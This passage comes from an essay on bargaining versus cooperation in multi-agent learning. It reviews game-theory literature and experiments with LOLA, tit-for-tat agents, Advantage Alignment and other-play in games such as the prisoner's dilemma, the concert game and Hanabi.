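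Stastny and colleagues compared trained AI agents to a buyer in Schelling's essay who can't offer more than $16,000 because the board has authorised only that much and can't meet again for months. Training can similarly fix which trade-offs an agent will accept, and that agent may meet another trained to accept different ones. Schelling noted that a negotiator can hold out more convincingly for a principle, such as raises that match the cost of living, than for an arbitrary figure like $2.07½ an hour. A defensible rule for dividing the gains can likewise make it easier for an agent to refuse any other division, so having good reasons doesn't necessarily soften the conflict.

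### One game for every problem

Political scientists nevertheless came to rely on the prisoner's dilemma. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to the "mistaken tendency" to treat it as the only problem of cooperation. Snidal meant coordination games to supplement the prisoner's dilemma.

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that in disputes over broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing, states disagreed over "which point along the Pareto frontier should be chosen". The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no state can gain without another losing. Before the 1970s, states divided the radio spectrum with little conflict because they mainly wanted to avoid results that nobody liked. New technologies then shifted power between states, and they began to fight over shares. Krasner argued that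 relative power mostly decided who won, and that the usual analysis obscured this because a well-designed institution looks like the whole solution when everyone can gain.

If the outcome of bargaining depends on who has less to lose, a high score may reflect a strong starting position rather than bargaining ability. A test would have to separate the two, for example by having every agent play both sides.

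Lawyers have also focused on the prisoner's dilemma. In *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, McAdams (2008) searched a database of law journals and found 3,051 documents that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma but only 75 that mentioned Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. The gap overstates the neglect, since a lawyer can write about bargaining without naming a game. But McAdams's explanation is convincing. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, so it gives a clear prediction, and solving it makes everyone better off, so recommending a solution is uncontroversial. Coordination games often force a choice between people with conflicting preferences, which requires a contestable theory of fairness. Benchmark designers have much the same reasons to prefer the prisoner's dilemma.

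McAdams also showed that the story needs only a small change. A prosecutor can convict two prisoners of an offence and of conspiring to commit it. If both prisoners say that the same one acted alone, the conspiracy charge fails and the other goes free. Each would rather the other took the blame, but if each names the other, their accounts conflict and the plan fails.

### Bargain first, enforce later

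Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thought that most cases involve both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem, so asking which game describes a given case is the wrong question. Governments can write a trade or arms treaty in many ways and rank the versions differently, so they first have to choose one. Once they have signed, each may be tempted to cheat. Fearon therefore modelled cooperation as a bargaining phase followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the payoffs for mutual cooperation.

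In the model, two states can choose between two deals for dividing a benefit of 1 per year from cooperation. In Fearon's numerical example, one deal gives the whole benefit to the first state and the other gives it all to the second. Until they agree, each state loses 5 per year, so even the worse deal is much better than none. Each state holds out until one gives in.

The enforcement phase works as in older theories of cooperation. If either state catches the other cheating, both defect forever. A state keeps the deal as long as

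r × L ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)],

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future, L is the time it takes to detect cheating, a is its yearly payoff while it cheats undetected, c is its yearly loss without cooperation, and z is its yearly payoff from the deal. The condition has to hold for both states. Patience makes it easier to satisfy, and so does faster detection. When the states have equal costs, an even split is the easiest deal to enforce because the side with the smaller share has more reason to cheat.

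In the bargaining phase, patience has the opposite effect. With a discount rate of 10% a year, getting the better deal forever is worth 1/0.1 = 10 more today than getting the worse one. Each year of holding out loses a state 5, so waiting breaks even when the other state gives in at a rate of 0.5 per year (0.5 × 10 = 5). At any other rate, the state would either hold out for now or concede at once. The same goes for the other state, so the combined rate of giving in is 1 per year. The average wait is therefore one year, and there is a 63% chance of agreement within the first year.

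If the discount rate falls to 2%, the prize grows to 50 while the yearly loss from waiting stays the same. Each state now gives in at a rate of only 0.1 per year, and the average wait is five years. The table below extends the example, assuming a state gets 2 per year while it cheats undetected.

| Yearly discount rate | Slowest detection at which both states keep the deal | Average wait for agreement | Chance of agreement within a year |
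|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 years | 0.2 years | 99% |
| 10% | 12.5 years | 1 year | 63% |
| 2% | 63 years | 5 years | 18% |

Patient states can keep deals that are very hard to monitor, but take longer to make them. These waiting times come from the slowest equilibrium. In others, one side may give in at once. In this example, delay destroys one eleventh of the discounted gains from agreement at every discount rate, because patient states wait longer but mind waiting less. A benchmark that stopped after a fixed number of rounds and counted agreements would still score the patient pair lower.

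Schelling had seen both effects without the mathematics. People who expect to deal with each other again can build trust through small bargains, which makes larger promises credible. They also have a reputation to protect, so a concession now may invite more demands later. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, makes a similar point about AI developers who have to choose compatible designs. Once their designs are compatible, neither gains by deviating. But if they expect to choose again, either may benefit from skipping a round of coordination in the hope that the other will give way.

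Fearon's result depends on there being only two deals. In the standard model, two sides that know each other's costs and can propose any split agree at once, however patient they are. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* also finds immediate agreement between bargainers familiar with each other, in a recent model with costly concessions. With private information, only some equilibria have long delays. But Fearon cites work by Abreu and Gul in which uncertainty about the other side's bargaining strategy brings the stand-offs back under almost any rules for making offers. That uncertainty seems likely when agents from different developers meet.

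Fearon's historical cases fit the theory but don't prove it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military output indefinitely and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon took this as a sign that the early arms race was partly a contest to see who would give in first. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would have had good reason to stop building arms.

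Fearon acknowledged a selection problem. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over a deal they expect nobody to keep, so recorded negotiations tend to come from cases where enforcement looked manageable. Bargaining then appears to be the main obstacle even if enforcement problems prevented many other deals. Drezner (2000) found the reverse pattern in economic sanctions imposed by several countries together, which failed mainly because firms evaded them or governments dropped out, not because of bargaining problems.

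A typical social-dilemma benchmark starts in what Fearon calls the enforcement phase. The designer has already chosen the deal, and the agents only have to keep it. A good score is evidence about enforcement, which Drezner's findings suggest is sometimes the harder part. It would also be evidence about bargaining if the same traits helped with both. But patience, the most obvious candidate, makes cooperation easier to sustain and also gives an agent more reason to hold out for better terms. So we can't tell from theory alone whether good cooperators should be better or worse bargainers.

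### The prisoner's dilemma has terms too

A defender of the standard benchmarks can reply that the agents do have to choose a deal. The folk theorem, a basic result about repeated games, implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as the payoffs are possible in the game and give each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player can guarantee itself −2 by always defecting.

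One such deal is the one from the previous section, in which the row player defects in one round out of five, the column player always cooperates, and the payoffs average (−0.8, −1.4). The row player would prefer to defect more often, up to half the time. At that point the payoffs average (−0.5, −2), and the column player gains nothing from the deal. The column player would prefer the same arrangement with the roles reversed. Infinitely many Pareto-optimal deals lie between these extremes, and the players rank them in opposite orders.

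As in Fearon's model, players must be more patient to sustain an unequal deal. If the punishment is permanent defection, steady cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. If the deal lets the row player defect every fifth round, that chance must be at least about three quarters. Otherwise, the column player does better by defecting just before the round in which the row player is due to defect.

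In the one-in-five arrangement, 90% of all moves are cooperative, but compared with mutual defection, the row player gains 1.2 per round and the column player 0.6. A benchmark that only counted cooperative moves would not show that one player gains twice as much as the other.

Players rarely have to think about these deals because steady cooperation stands out. It treats both players alike, and moving away from it lowers their combined payoff, since each time the row player defects alone, it gains 1 and the column player loses 2. That is why the welfare functions all select (−1, −1).

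Changing one payoff makes the rules disagree. Suppose the row player gets 2 instead of 0 when it defects alone. Both players still gain by defecting in any single round, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the game is still a social dilemma. Compared with mutual cooperation, a lone defection by the row player now raises its payoff by 3 and lowers the column player's by 2. Under the egalitarian rule, the row player never defects. Under the Nash rule it defects in one round out of twelve, and under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in about one out of ten. Under the utilitarian rule it defects as often as the column player will tolerate, which is up to half the time.

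Fearon mentioned the folk-theorem objection in a footnote and granted that nearly every repeated game with mixed interests can be a bargaining problem. But Fearon found it hard to see the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of how people bargain. The players can't make offers, for example. A player could defect every fifth round and hope its partner saw this as a proposal, but the partner might just as easily take it for cheating or a mistake.

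Calling one outcome "cooperation" can also hide the bargaining it took to reach it. Fearon raised this about an analysis of American and Soviet arms policy that treated missile defence, multiple warheads and anti-satellite weapons each as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fearon thought the two governments could have settled each issue in many ways, and that the supposed cooperative outcome was just the one that stood out.

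The standard benchmarks therefore contain a bargaining problem, but its answer is obvious. Agents that succeed can find that answer and stick to it, which is an achievement for agents that learn by trial and error. Their success is much weaker evidence of what they would do if no answer stood out.

This also suggests an extra test that would be easy to run. A researcher could keep the prisoner's dilemma and pair the agent with a partner that insists on defecting every fifth round. An agent that accepts gets −1.4, and one that refuses gets −2 unless the partner backs down. Accepting is better if the partner will never change, but refusing may be better if the partner is only testing whether the agent will accept. The usual measures would count the refusal as a failure to cooperate.

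### When the obvious choice stops working

Schelling used the term "focal point" for an equilibrium that people choose because a commonly known cue makes it stand out. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes one of his examples, in which two armies that can't communicate both halt at a prominent feature of the landscape. Stopping there may leave one army with more territory, but Schelling thought that rational commanders would accept this because each would expect the other to stop there.

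*Focal Points and Payoff Information* reports that prominent labels are very effective in pure coordination games, where players have no conflict of interest. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested whether labels still work when there is a small conflict. In one game, they asked people to imagine playing with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student, and the two players had to choose between Chicago skyscrapers without talking. A match was worth the same to both players in the symmetric version, but in the asymmetric version the payoffs differed, so each player had a reason to prefer a different building.

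When payoffs were equal, players often coordinated on the more prominent label. Even a tiny difference in payoffs made the labels much less effective, and many pairs failed to match. The pattern of failures varied in complicated ways with the size of the difference. Crawford and colleagues suggested that players reasoned only a few steps ahead about each other's choices, and so never reached an equilibrium.

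A weaker cue can make coordination much less likely. If nine people in ten choose the famous building over the other one, two strangers end up at the same building 82% of the time. If only six in ten choose it, they meet 52% of the time, barely better than if each tossed a coin. Coordination can fail because each player becomes a little less sure of what the other will find obvious, even if neither becomes stubborn.

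These results count against Schelling's prediction that players would follow a cue even when it favoured one of them. Isoni and colleagues (2013) found more support for it in a different task, the bargaining table, which researchers have since adapted for language models. Two people look at a table with valuable discs on it, and each privately claims some of them. If their claims don't overlap, each person keeps what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. A disc's position doesn't affect its value, but a disc near one player's side seems to belong to that player. Such cues helped people divide the discs without talking, even though their interests conflicted.

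The kind of cue may explain part of the difference. A famous building stands out equally to both players, so it doesn't help them decide who should get more, whereas a disc's position suggests who should own it. If this explanation is right, a prominent label won't be enough to make a bargaining game easy, but a cue that assigns shares might be.

Both experiments involved people choosing without communicating, so we can't infer from them how an AI agent would behave over hundreds of rounds. They do show that the obvious answer is unusually easy to find when payoffs are equal, as they are for mutual cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma. A researcher could check whether an agent depends on an obvious answer by separately changing the names of the moves and the gap between the players' payoffs. An agent that cooperates only while one option is called "cooperate" and pays both players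 the same has learned to recognise a focal point, and it may have no way to settle a dispute without one.

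## What happened when algorithms that cooperate in social dilemmas met a bargaining problem?

Theory alone can't settle whether agents that cooperate well also bargain well, so Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021. They used two learning algorithms that had cooperated in social dilemmas, trained pairs of agents on several games, and then matched agents from different training runs. Their March working draft covers two games with payoff tables, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the repeated concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The November paper, which they presented at two workshops of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, adds two grid-world games.

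In the prisoner's dilemma, agents kept cooperating with partners they had never met, but in the concert game such pairs often got little or nothing. How much we can conclude about bargaining from this depends on how the algorithms work and what else differed between the games.

### An algorithm that shapes its partner's learning

The first algorithm is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Training adjusts an agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its policy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, five parameters are enough: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. An ordinary "naive" learner repeatedly nudges its parameters in the direction that would raise its own reward if its partner's policy stayed the same. Two naive learners usually end up defecting.

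A LOLA agent also allows for the partner's next nudge. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave this update rule for agent 1:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

θ₁ stands for agent 1's parameters, and V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected total rewards. The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for the effect of small changes in agent 1's and agent 2's parameters, while δ and η are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. The term δ ∇₁V₁ is the naive learner's nudge. The last term multiplies what agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's parameters (∇₂V₁) by agent 1's influence on the direction in which the partner learns (∇₁∇₂V₂). The unusual step, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, is to treat the partner's next update as a function of the agent's own parameters.

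In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces reciprocity. Agent 1 gains if its partner learns to cooperate more. The partner will learn to do so only if cooperating raises its own reward, which is more likely if agent 1 tends to answer cooperation with cooperation. The last term therefore pushes agent 1 towards tit-for-tat. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to permanent defection, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat about 81% of the time. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This share fell to around 60% when each agent had to infer the other's parameters from its behaviour.

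Shaping a partner's learning can also get an agent a better deal. When a LOLA agent trained with a naive learner, its average reward was −1.28 and its partner's was −1.54. Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner.

The same rule can be applied to a single round of the concert game in which each agent has just one parameter, its probability of choosing Bach. If both start at one half, the naive term pushes the row player towards Bach with a strength of 1 and the column player towards Stravinsky with a strength of 0.5. The shaping term adds 3η to both, so each agent moves faster towards its own favourite. If the row player has instead settled on Bach and the column player on Stravinsky, both get nothing. The naive term then pushes each towards the other's concert, with strengths of 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player, but the shaping term pushes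 each towards its own favourite with a strength of 12η, so neither moves if η is greater than 1/6.

In this deadlock, each agent holds out because it predicts that the other will give in at its next learning step. *COLA* (2022), a later paper that proposes a corrected version of LOLA, calls this behaviour "arrogant". A LOLA agent treats its partner as a naive learner that it can shape, and does not account for the partner shaping it in return. In the experiments, which used repeated games with richer policies, agents that trained together mostly avoided deadlock.

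### An algorithm that detects and punishes defection

The second algorithm is approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Lerer and Peysakhovich designed to carry tit-for-tat over to games where "cooperate" isn't a button to press. Stastny and colleagues used a modified version:

1. Train a cooperative policy for each player so that together they maximise a chosen welfare function. The original algorithm always used the sum of the payoffs.
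2. Train a punishment policy. The original was simply selfish, but Stastny and colleagues used one that makes the partner's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, compare the reward the partner got from its actual move with what it would have got from the move that the cooperative policy prescribes. The difference counts as a debit against the partner.
4. If the debit grows too large, switch to the punishment policy. Simulate the game 20 steps ahead to decide how long the punishment should last, and then return to cooperation.

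The designer chooses the welfare function that a tit-for-tat agent follows, whereas a LOLA agent optimizes only its own reward. Both algorithms need access to the partner's rewards, and tit-for-tat agents need it even during play. Real negotiators often lack this information, so the agents had an easier task in that respect.

Stastny and colleagues trained some tit-for-tat agents on the utilitarian rule and others on an inequity-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty from the sum of the payoffs. The penalty is β times the gap between the players' recent rewards. In the draft, they say they chose these rules largely because standard reinforcement learning can handle them. If the penalty applied to each round's payoffs, Bach would be worth 5 − 3β and Stravinsky 4, so Stravinsky would score higher only when β is above one third. With a smaller β, both kinds of agent would choose Bach and there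 would be no dispute.

### The four games

In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, players are tempted to defect but have no competing impartial rules to disagree about. The concert game gives them such a disagreement, with no temptation to defect.

For the November paper, Stastny and colleagues designed an asymmetric Coin Game that has both features. A red and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at once. One is a joint coin (called a Cooperation coin in the paper), which the agents can collect only by stepping onto it at the same moment. The other is an individual coin (a Disagreement coin), which only the agent of the same colour can collect. Total reward is highest if the agents always take the joint coin together, but one of them gains more from this than the other. Under a rule that takes equality into account, the less favoured agent can take an individual coin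 now and then without retaliation.

| Game | Temptation to defect? | Do impartial rules disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

### Strangers at the concert

The March draft gives average payoffs in the concert game, based on 40 training runs of each kind. "Same run" means self-play and "different runs" means cross-play.

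| Agents | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each, different runs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

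When LOLA agents trained together, nearly all the pairs found an efficient arrangement, but not always the same one. Some always went to Bach (4, 1), some always went to Stravinsky (2, 2), and some alternated (3, 1.5). The policies depended only on the previous round, which is why no other patterns appeared. In all three, the row player's payoff plus twice the column player's is 6, so this sum gives a rough measure of efficiency that doesn't favour any of them. By this measure, LOLA agents from the same run achieved 90% of what was possible, while agents from different runs achieved 45%.

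Two players who each tossed a private coin to pick a concert would average 1.5 and 0.75, or 50% on the same measure. So the trained agents did no better with strangers than if they had chosen at random. (The cross-play average comes from 40 randomly drawn pairs, so the small gap between 45% and 50% may be noise.)

The tit-for-tat agents show the effect of the welfare function more clearly. Agents from different runs did almost as well as agents from the same run if they used the same welfare function, and got nothing if they used different ones, regardless of which player used which. Like the two companies in the first section, agents that each chose the other's favourite concert still ended up at different concerts.

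The agents also missed each other in all 100 rounds of an episode. A missed concert lowers the partner's reward too, so the agent records no debit and never starts to punish. Stastny and colleagues think it is right not to treat a difference of principle as defection, but the algorithm has no other way to respond to such a difference.

None of this happened in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the November paper, every pair of LOLA agents from different runs cooperated there, and in the original Coin Game both algorithms typically kept cooperating with agents they had not trained with.

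### When it matters who follows which rule

In the asymmetric Coin Game, the outcome depended on which player followed which rule. The November paper reports these scores for tit-for-tat agents from different runs. A score of 1 means the best possible outcome under at least one of the two rules, and 0 means nobody collects anything.

| | Column agent utilitarian | Column agent inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
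| **Row agent utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **Row agent inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Two of these pairings combine different rules. One scored 0.12, a near-total failure, and the other scored 0.92, better than two utilitarian agents did together.

The table doesn't show which agent gains more from the joint coins, but the rules of the game suggest it is the row agent. Suppose the favoured agent is utilitarian and the other is inequity-averse. The less favoured agent sometimes takes an individual coin to even out the payoffs. Under the utilitarian rule this counts as defection, so the favoured agent punishes it. Stastny and colleagues saw tit-for-tat agents in this game punish moves that served an impartial rule.

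When the agents swap rules, the favoured agent is willing to let its partner take individual coins, but the partner is utilitarian and always goes for the joint coin instead, so neither agent sees anything to punish. Each claims less than the other would have allowed. This is the easy case in Birkeland and Tungodden's model, where the two claims add up to no more than the whole.

The definition of equilibrium supports the same conclusion. If two agents that follow the same rule are in equilibrium, an agent that replaces one of them can't earn more than the one it replaced. So an agent whose partner follows a different rule earns at most what it would have earned by adopting the partner's rule. If each agent's rule favours its own side, that limit is the worse of the agent's two possible deals, and both agents stand to lose. If each rule favours the other side, the limit is the better deal,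 and neither has to lose. An appendix to the November paper gives the worse deal as the limit for every pairing, but equilibrium guarantees this only when each rule favours the agent that follows it.

Even modest agents can fail, as they did in the concert game, where agents get nothing unless they make the same choice. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the agents lose very little when neither insists on a particular coin. Many real negotiations seem closer to the Coin Game, since an employer who offers more than the union planned to ask for will probably get a contract.

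The companies that train the agents are unlikely to pick rules at random. A company whose agent gains less from the joint coins has an obvious reason to train it to dislike inequality, and one whose agent gains more has an obvious reason to train it to maximise the total. Both could defend their choice sincerely, but together they would produce the bad pairing, which scores 0.12. If they picked at random, they would end up in that pairing only half of the times that their rules differed.

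The failure was so severe partly because of the modified punishment policy. An agent that minimises its partner's reward can stand still so that neither agent collects the joint coin, but then it doesn't collect its own individual coin either. The selfish punishment in the original algorithm would presumably have let both agents collect some individual coins, so the same dispute would have reduced their rewards less.

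The evidence from LOLA is much weaker in this game. Most LOLA agents learned fairly egalitarian policies. The researchers labelled the agents that were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" so that they could compare pairs with the same label to pairs with different labels. The pairs with different labels did only slightly worse.

### Two differences at once

The contrast between the prisoner's dilemma and the concert game is striking, but the games differ in two ways. The concert game adds a dispute over terms and removes the temptation to defect. Stastny and colleagues themselves point out that the concert game is not a social dilemma.

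Removing the temptation to defect should make cooperation easier, so it can't explain why the agents failed. A more important difference is that agents in the concert game have to match each other, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation is the same move for everyone. Agents from separate runs might fail to match even without any conflict of interest, just as two strangers may disagree about which side of a corridor to walk on. A pure coordination game would have shown how much of the loss comes from such mismatches alone.

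For the tit-for-tat agents, the pairs that shared a rule are a good comparison. They played the same game, had the same need to match, and also came from different runs, yet they lost almost nothing. So the drop from (3.87, 0.97) or (2, 2) to (0, 0) must come from the difference in rules. But this result is nearly inevitable, because once one agent has learned to go to Bach every night and the other to Stravinsky, the payoff table determines what they get. The experiment mainly confirms that nothing in the algorithm corrects the mismatch.

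The concert game offers no such comparison for LOLA because nobody gave the agents a rule. The researchers sorted the trained pairs afterwards by the welfare function that their payoffs fit. They also expected LOLA to fail in the symmetric version of the game, where every impartial rule accepts a fair coin toss, so agents that fail there have not settled on a convention rather than disagreed over principles. LOLA's poor results with agents it hadn't trained with are still evidence against success in the prisoner's dilemma carrying over, but they don't show that normative disagreement is the reason.

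LOLA agents arrived at incompatible arrangements without anyone choosing them, which answers one objection to the tit-for-tat experiments. In those experiments, the researchers built in the conflict by choosing the rules, so the results show what happens if developers pick different rules, but not how often they will.

The researchers also discarded some training runs. Utilitarian tit-for-tat agents in the concert game sometimes learned to go to Stravinsky instead of Bach, and the November paper leaves those agents out, which makes the contrast between same-rule and different-rule pairs look sharper than it would be in practice. If one utilitarian run in ten ended at Stravinsky, two utilitarian agents from different runs would choose different concerts 18% of the time, while a utilitarian and an inequity-averse agent would choose the same one 10% of the time. In the asymmetric Coin Game,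 the researchers dropped LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins. That is easier to defend, because such agents provide no evidence about bargaining.

Stastny and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave the best results in self-play, which favoured familiar partners in both the social dilemmas and the bargaining problems. This can't explain why strangers still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. But settings chosen for good results with strangers might have produced agents that did better in the concert game, so the reported scores may understate what the algorithms can do.

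The agents also no longer learned during cross-play. This fits the scenario the researchers had in mind, where companies train agents separately and then deploy them, but LOLA was built for partners that learn. An agent that remembers only the last round can't tell that its partner has chosen Stravinsky 50 times in a row. Current language-model agents can read the whole history of a game, so they might break a deadlock that these agents could not.

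The original and asymmetric Coin Games make a fairer comparison, because both contain a temptation to defect. The 0.12 in the asymmetric game is therefore the best evidence in either version of the study that an algorithm that cooperates in a social dilemma can fail when there is a dispute over terms. The comparison is still imperfect, because the asymmetric game also adds coins that two agents must collect together. Comparing the standard prisoner's dilemma with the altered one from the previous section would be cleaner, because they differ in only one payoff.

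Both algorithms did well in the social dilemmas, and both had trouble in at least one bargaining problem. So cooperating with strangers in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't guarantee success in other games. But two algorithms are too few to show whether better cooperators tend to be better or worse bargainers. Testing that would take a larger set of algorithms that differ in how well they cooperate.

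### A negotiation game with nothing to dispute

Later work on shaping a partner's learning has used games that look more like bargaining. Stastny and colleagues noted in their draft that an earlier study of negotiation between learning agents hadn't tested agents from separate training runs. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested agents from ten separate training runs against one another in a negotiation game, but they first removed most of the bargaining from the game.

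Their algorithm, Advantage Alignment, is a simpler relative of LOLA. It uses an action's "advantage", which is how much better the action turns out than the agent's average prospects at that point. Ordinary learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces an agent's own advantage A₁ with

A* = A₁ + βγ × (sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage from the current move, β sets the weight of the added term (it has nothing to do with the inequality penalty above), and γ discounts for time, including in the sum. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and a move costs the agent 0.5 but gains its partner 1. If things have gone well so far and the sum is +2, then A* is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and the agent becomes more likely to do its partner this favour. If things have gone badly and the sum is −2, A* is −1.5 and the favour becomes less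 likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting behaviour closely resembles tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain technical conditions.

In the original negotiation game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide items. Each knows only its own values for the items, and if they reach no agreement, both get nothing. Duque and colleagues made the values public, because their algorithm would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners. They also replaced the alternating proposals with one round of simultaneous bids, and changed the rewards so that every negotiation yields some reward. Each agent bids between 0 and 5 for each item and receives its bid times its value for the item, divided by the sum of both bids or by 5, whichever is larger. One agent values each item at 5 and the other at 1.

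Duque and colleagues call this version a social dilemma, and its payoffs fit that description. When the row player values one item more and the column player values the other more, a cooperative agent bids 5 for its favourite and 1 for the other item, while a defector bids 5 for both.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
| **Defect** | 4.67, 2.67 | 3, 3 |

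With these two strategies, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents can choose any bids, they do best when each bids nothing for the item its partner prefers, which gives them 5 each. All four welfare functions select this arrangement because the agents' values for the items mirror each other. The agents therefore can't fail to reach a deal, though either one can still bid too high.

In this game, agents trained with a standard learning method bid high for everything. Agents trained to maximise the sum of the rewards did well together, but ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation by a partner that always bid high. Because training was unstable, Duque and colleagues used the version of each agent that earned the most during training. The results are good evidence that the algorithm can resist temptation and exploitation,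 but not that it can agree on terms, as the word "negotiation" might suggest. Restoring the zero payoff for failed talks and giving one side more of the valuable items would make the game a better test of whether it can agree on terms.

The theory gives no particular reason to expect success in such a test. Duque and colleagues proved that their added term vanishes at an equilibrium, so it doesn't push agents away from one they have reached. This is reassuring for the prisoner's dilemma. In the concert game, however, both concerts are equilibria, so if two pairs of agents had settled on different concerts, neither pair would have a reason to switch.

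Others have since used the method. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to be cooperative and hard to exploit, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies it to investment policies. In a bargaining problem, being cooperative can conflict with being hard to exploit, because an agent that gives way to a stubborn partner gets a deal, but on the partner's terms.

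One experiment by Duque and colleagues suggests where a dispute might appear. They also trained agents on a seven-player orchard from Melting Pot and varied the weight β. At β = 1, agents guarded their own bushes, ate the apples with some restraint, and fired at any agent that came close. At β = 2, agents in most runs moved between the bushes along fixed paths and left some apples on each. The roaming agents earned more as a group than the guarding agents but did poorly when greedy agents joined them.

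Guarding and roaming both work as ways to share an orchard, but they look incompatible because a guard would fire at a roaming agent following its usual path. The tests put five copies of the same agent in an orchard with two greedy agents, so guards and roamers never met. Mixing them would show whether two groups that both learned restraint can share the same trees.

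## Why does it matter who the test partner is?

Guards and roamers both look cooperative when each is tested only with its own kind. Agents that learn together often have trouble with unfamiliar partners, even when their interests don't conflict. Training rewards a pair for whatever works between them, including habits that no outsider could guess. A self-play score counts those habits as cooperative ability.

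Stastny and colleagues borrowed the cross-play test from research on games in which all players want the same thing. That research shows that self-play results can be very misleading and that agents can fail with unfamiliar partners for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that have to earn a shared reward with a partner they have never met. This setting is called zero-shot coordination because the agents can't practice together or agree on a strategy beforehand.

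In their simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten unlabelled levers. If they pull the same one, they get 1 point, and otherwise they get nothing. They can only guess, so they match one time in ten. Now suppose that one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Two strangers who guess among the other nine average about 0.11 points. If both pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, they get 0.9 points.

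Agents that train together have no reason to pull the lower-paying lever, because they can settle on one of the better levers and get the full point. In the experiment, self-play agents did this, then failed when paired with agents from other training runs.

The researchers found the same pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to build a stack of five cards in each of five colours, for up to 25 points. A hint reveals little by itself, so players develop conventions about what else it means. One self-play agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

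Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, and compared their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners:

| Training method | Same run | Different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play plus other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play plus both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Anyone who saw only the first column of scores would think the methods equally good. (Card prediction is an extra training task in which agents guess whether each of their cards is safe to play or discard. It encourages them to rely on what a hint actually reveals.)

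### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-play, proposed by Hu and colleagues, makes private codes useless during training. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of renaming things that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi. Each agent sees the colours in its own random arrangement, which changes from game to game. A code such as "blue means discard" stops working because the partner may see blue as green.

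Formally, self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest shared reward J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, relabelling can turn any of the nine better levers into any other, so an agent that favours one of them meets a partner at the same lever one time in nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent and always stays where it is, so agents learn to pull it.

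Other-play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and some private codes still work after the relabelling. For example, one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

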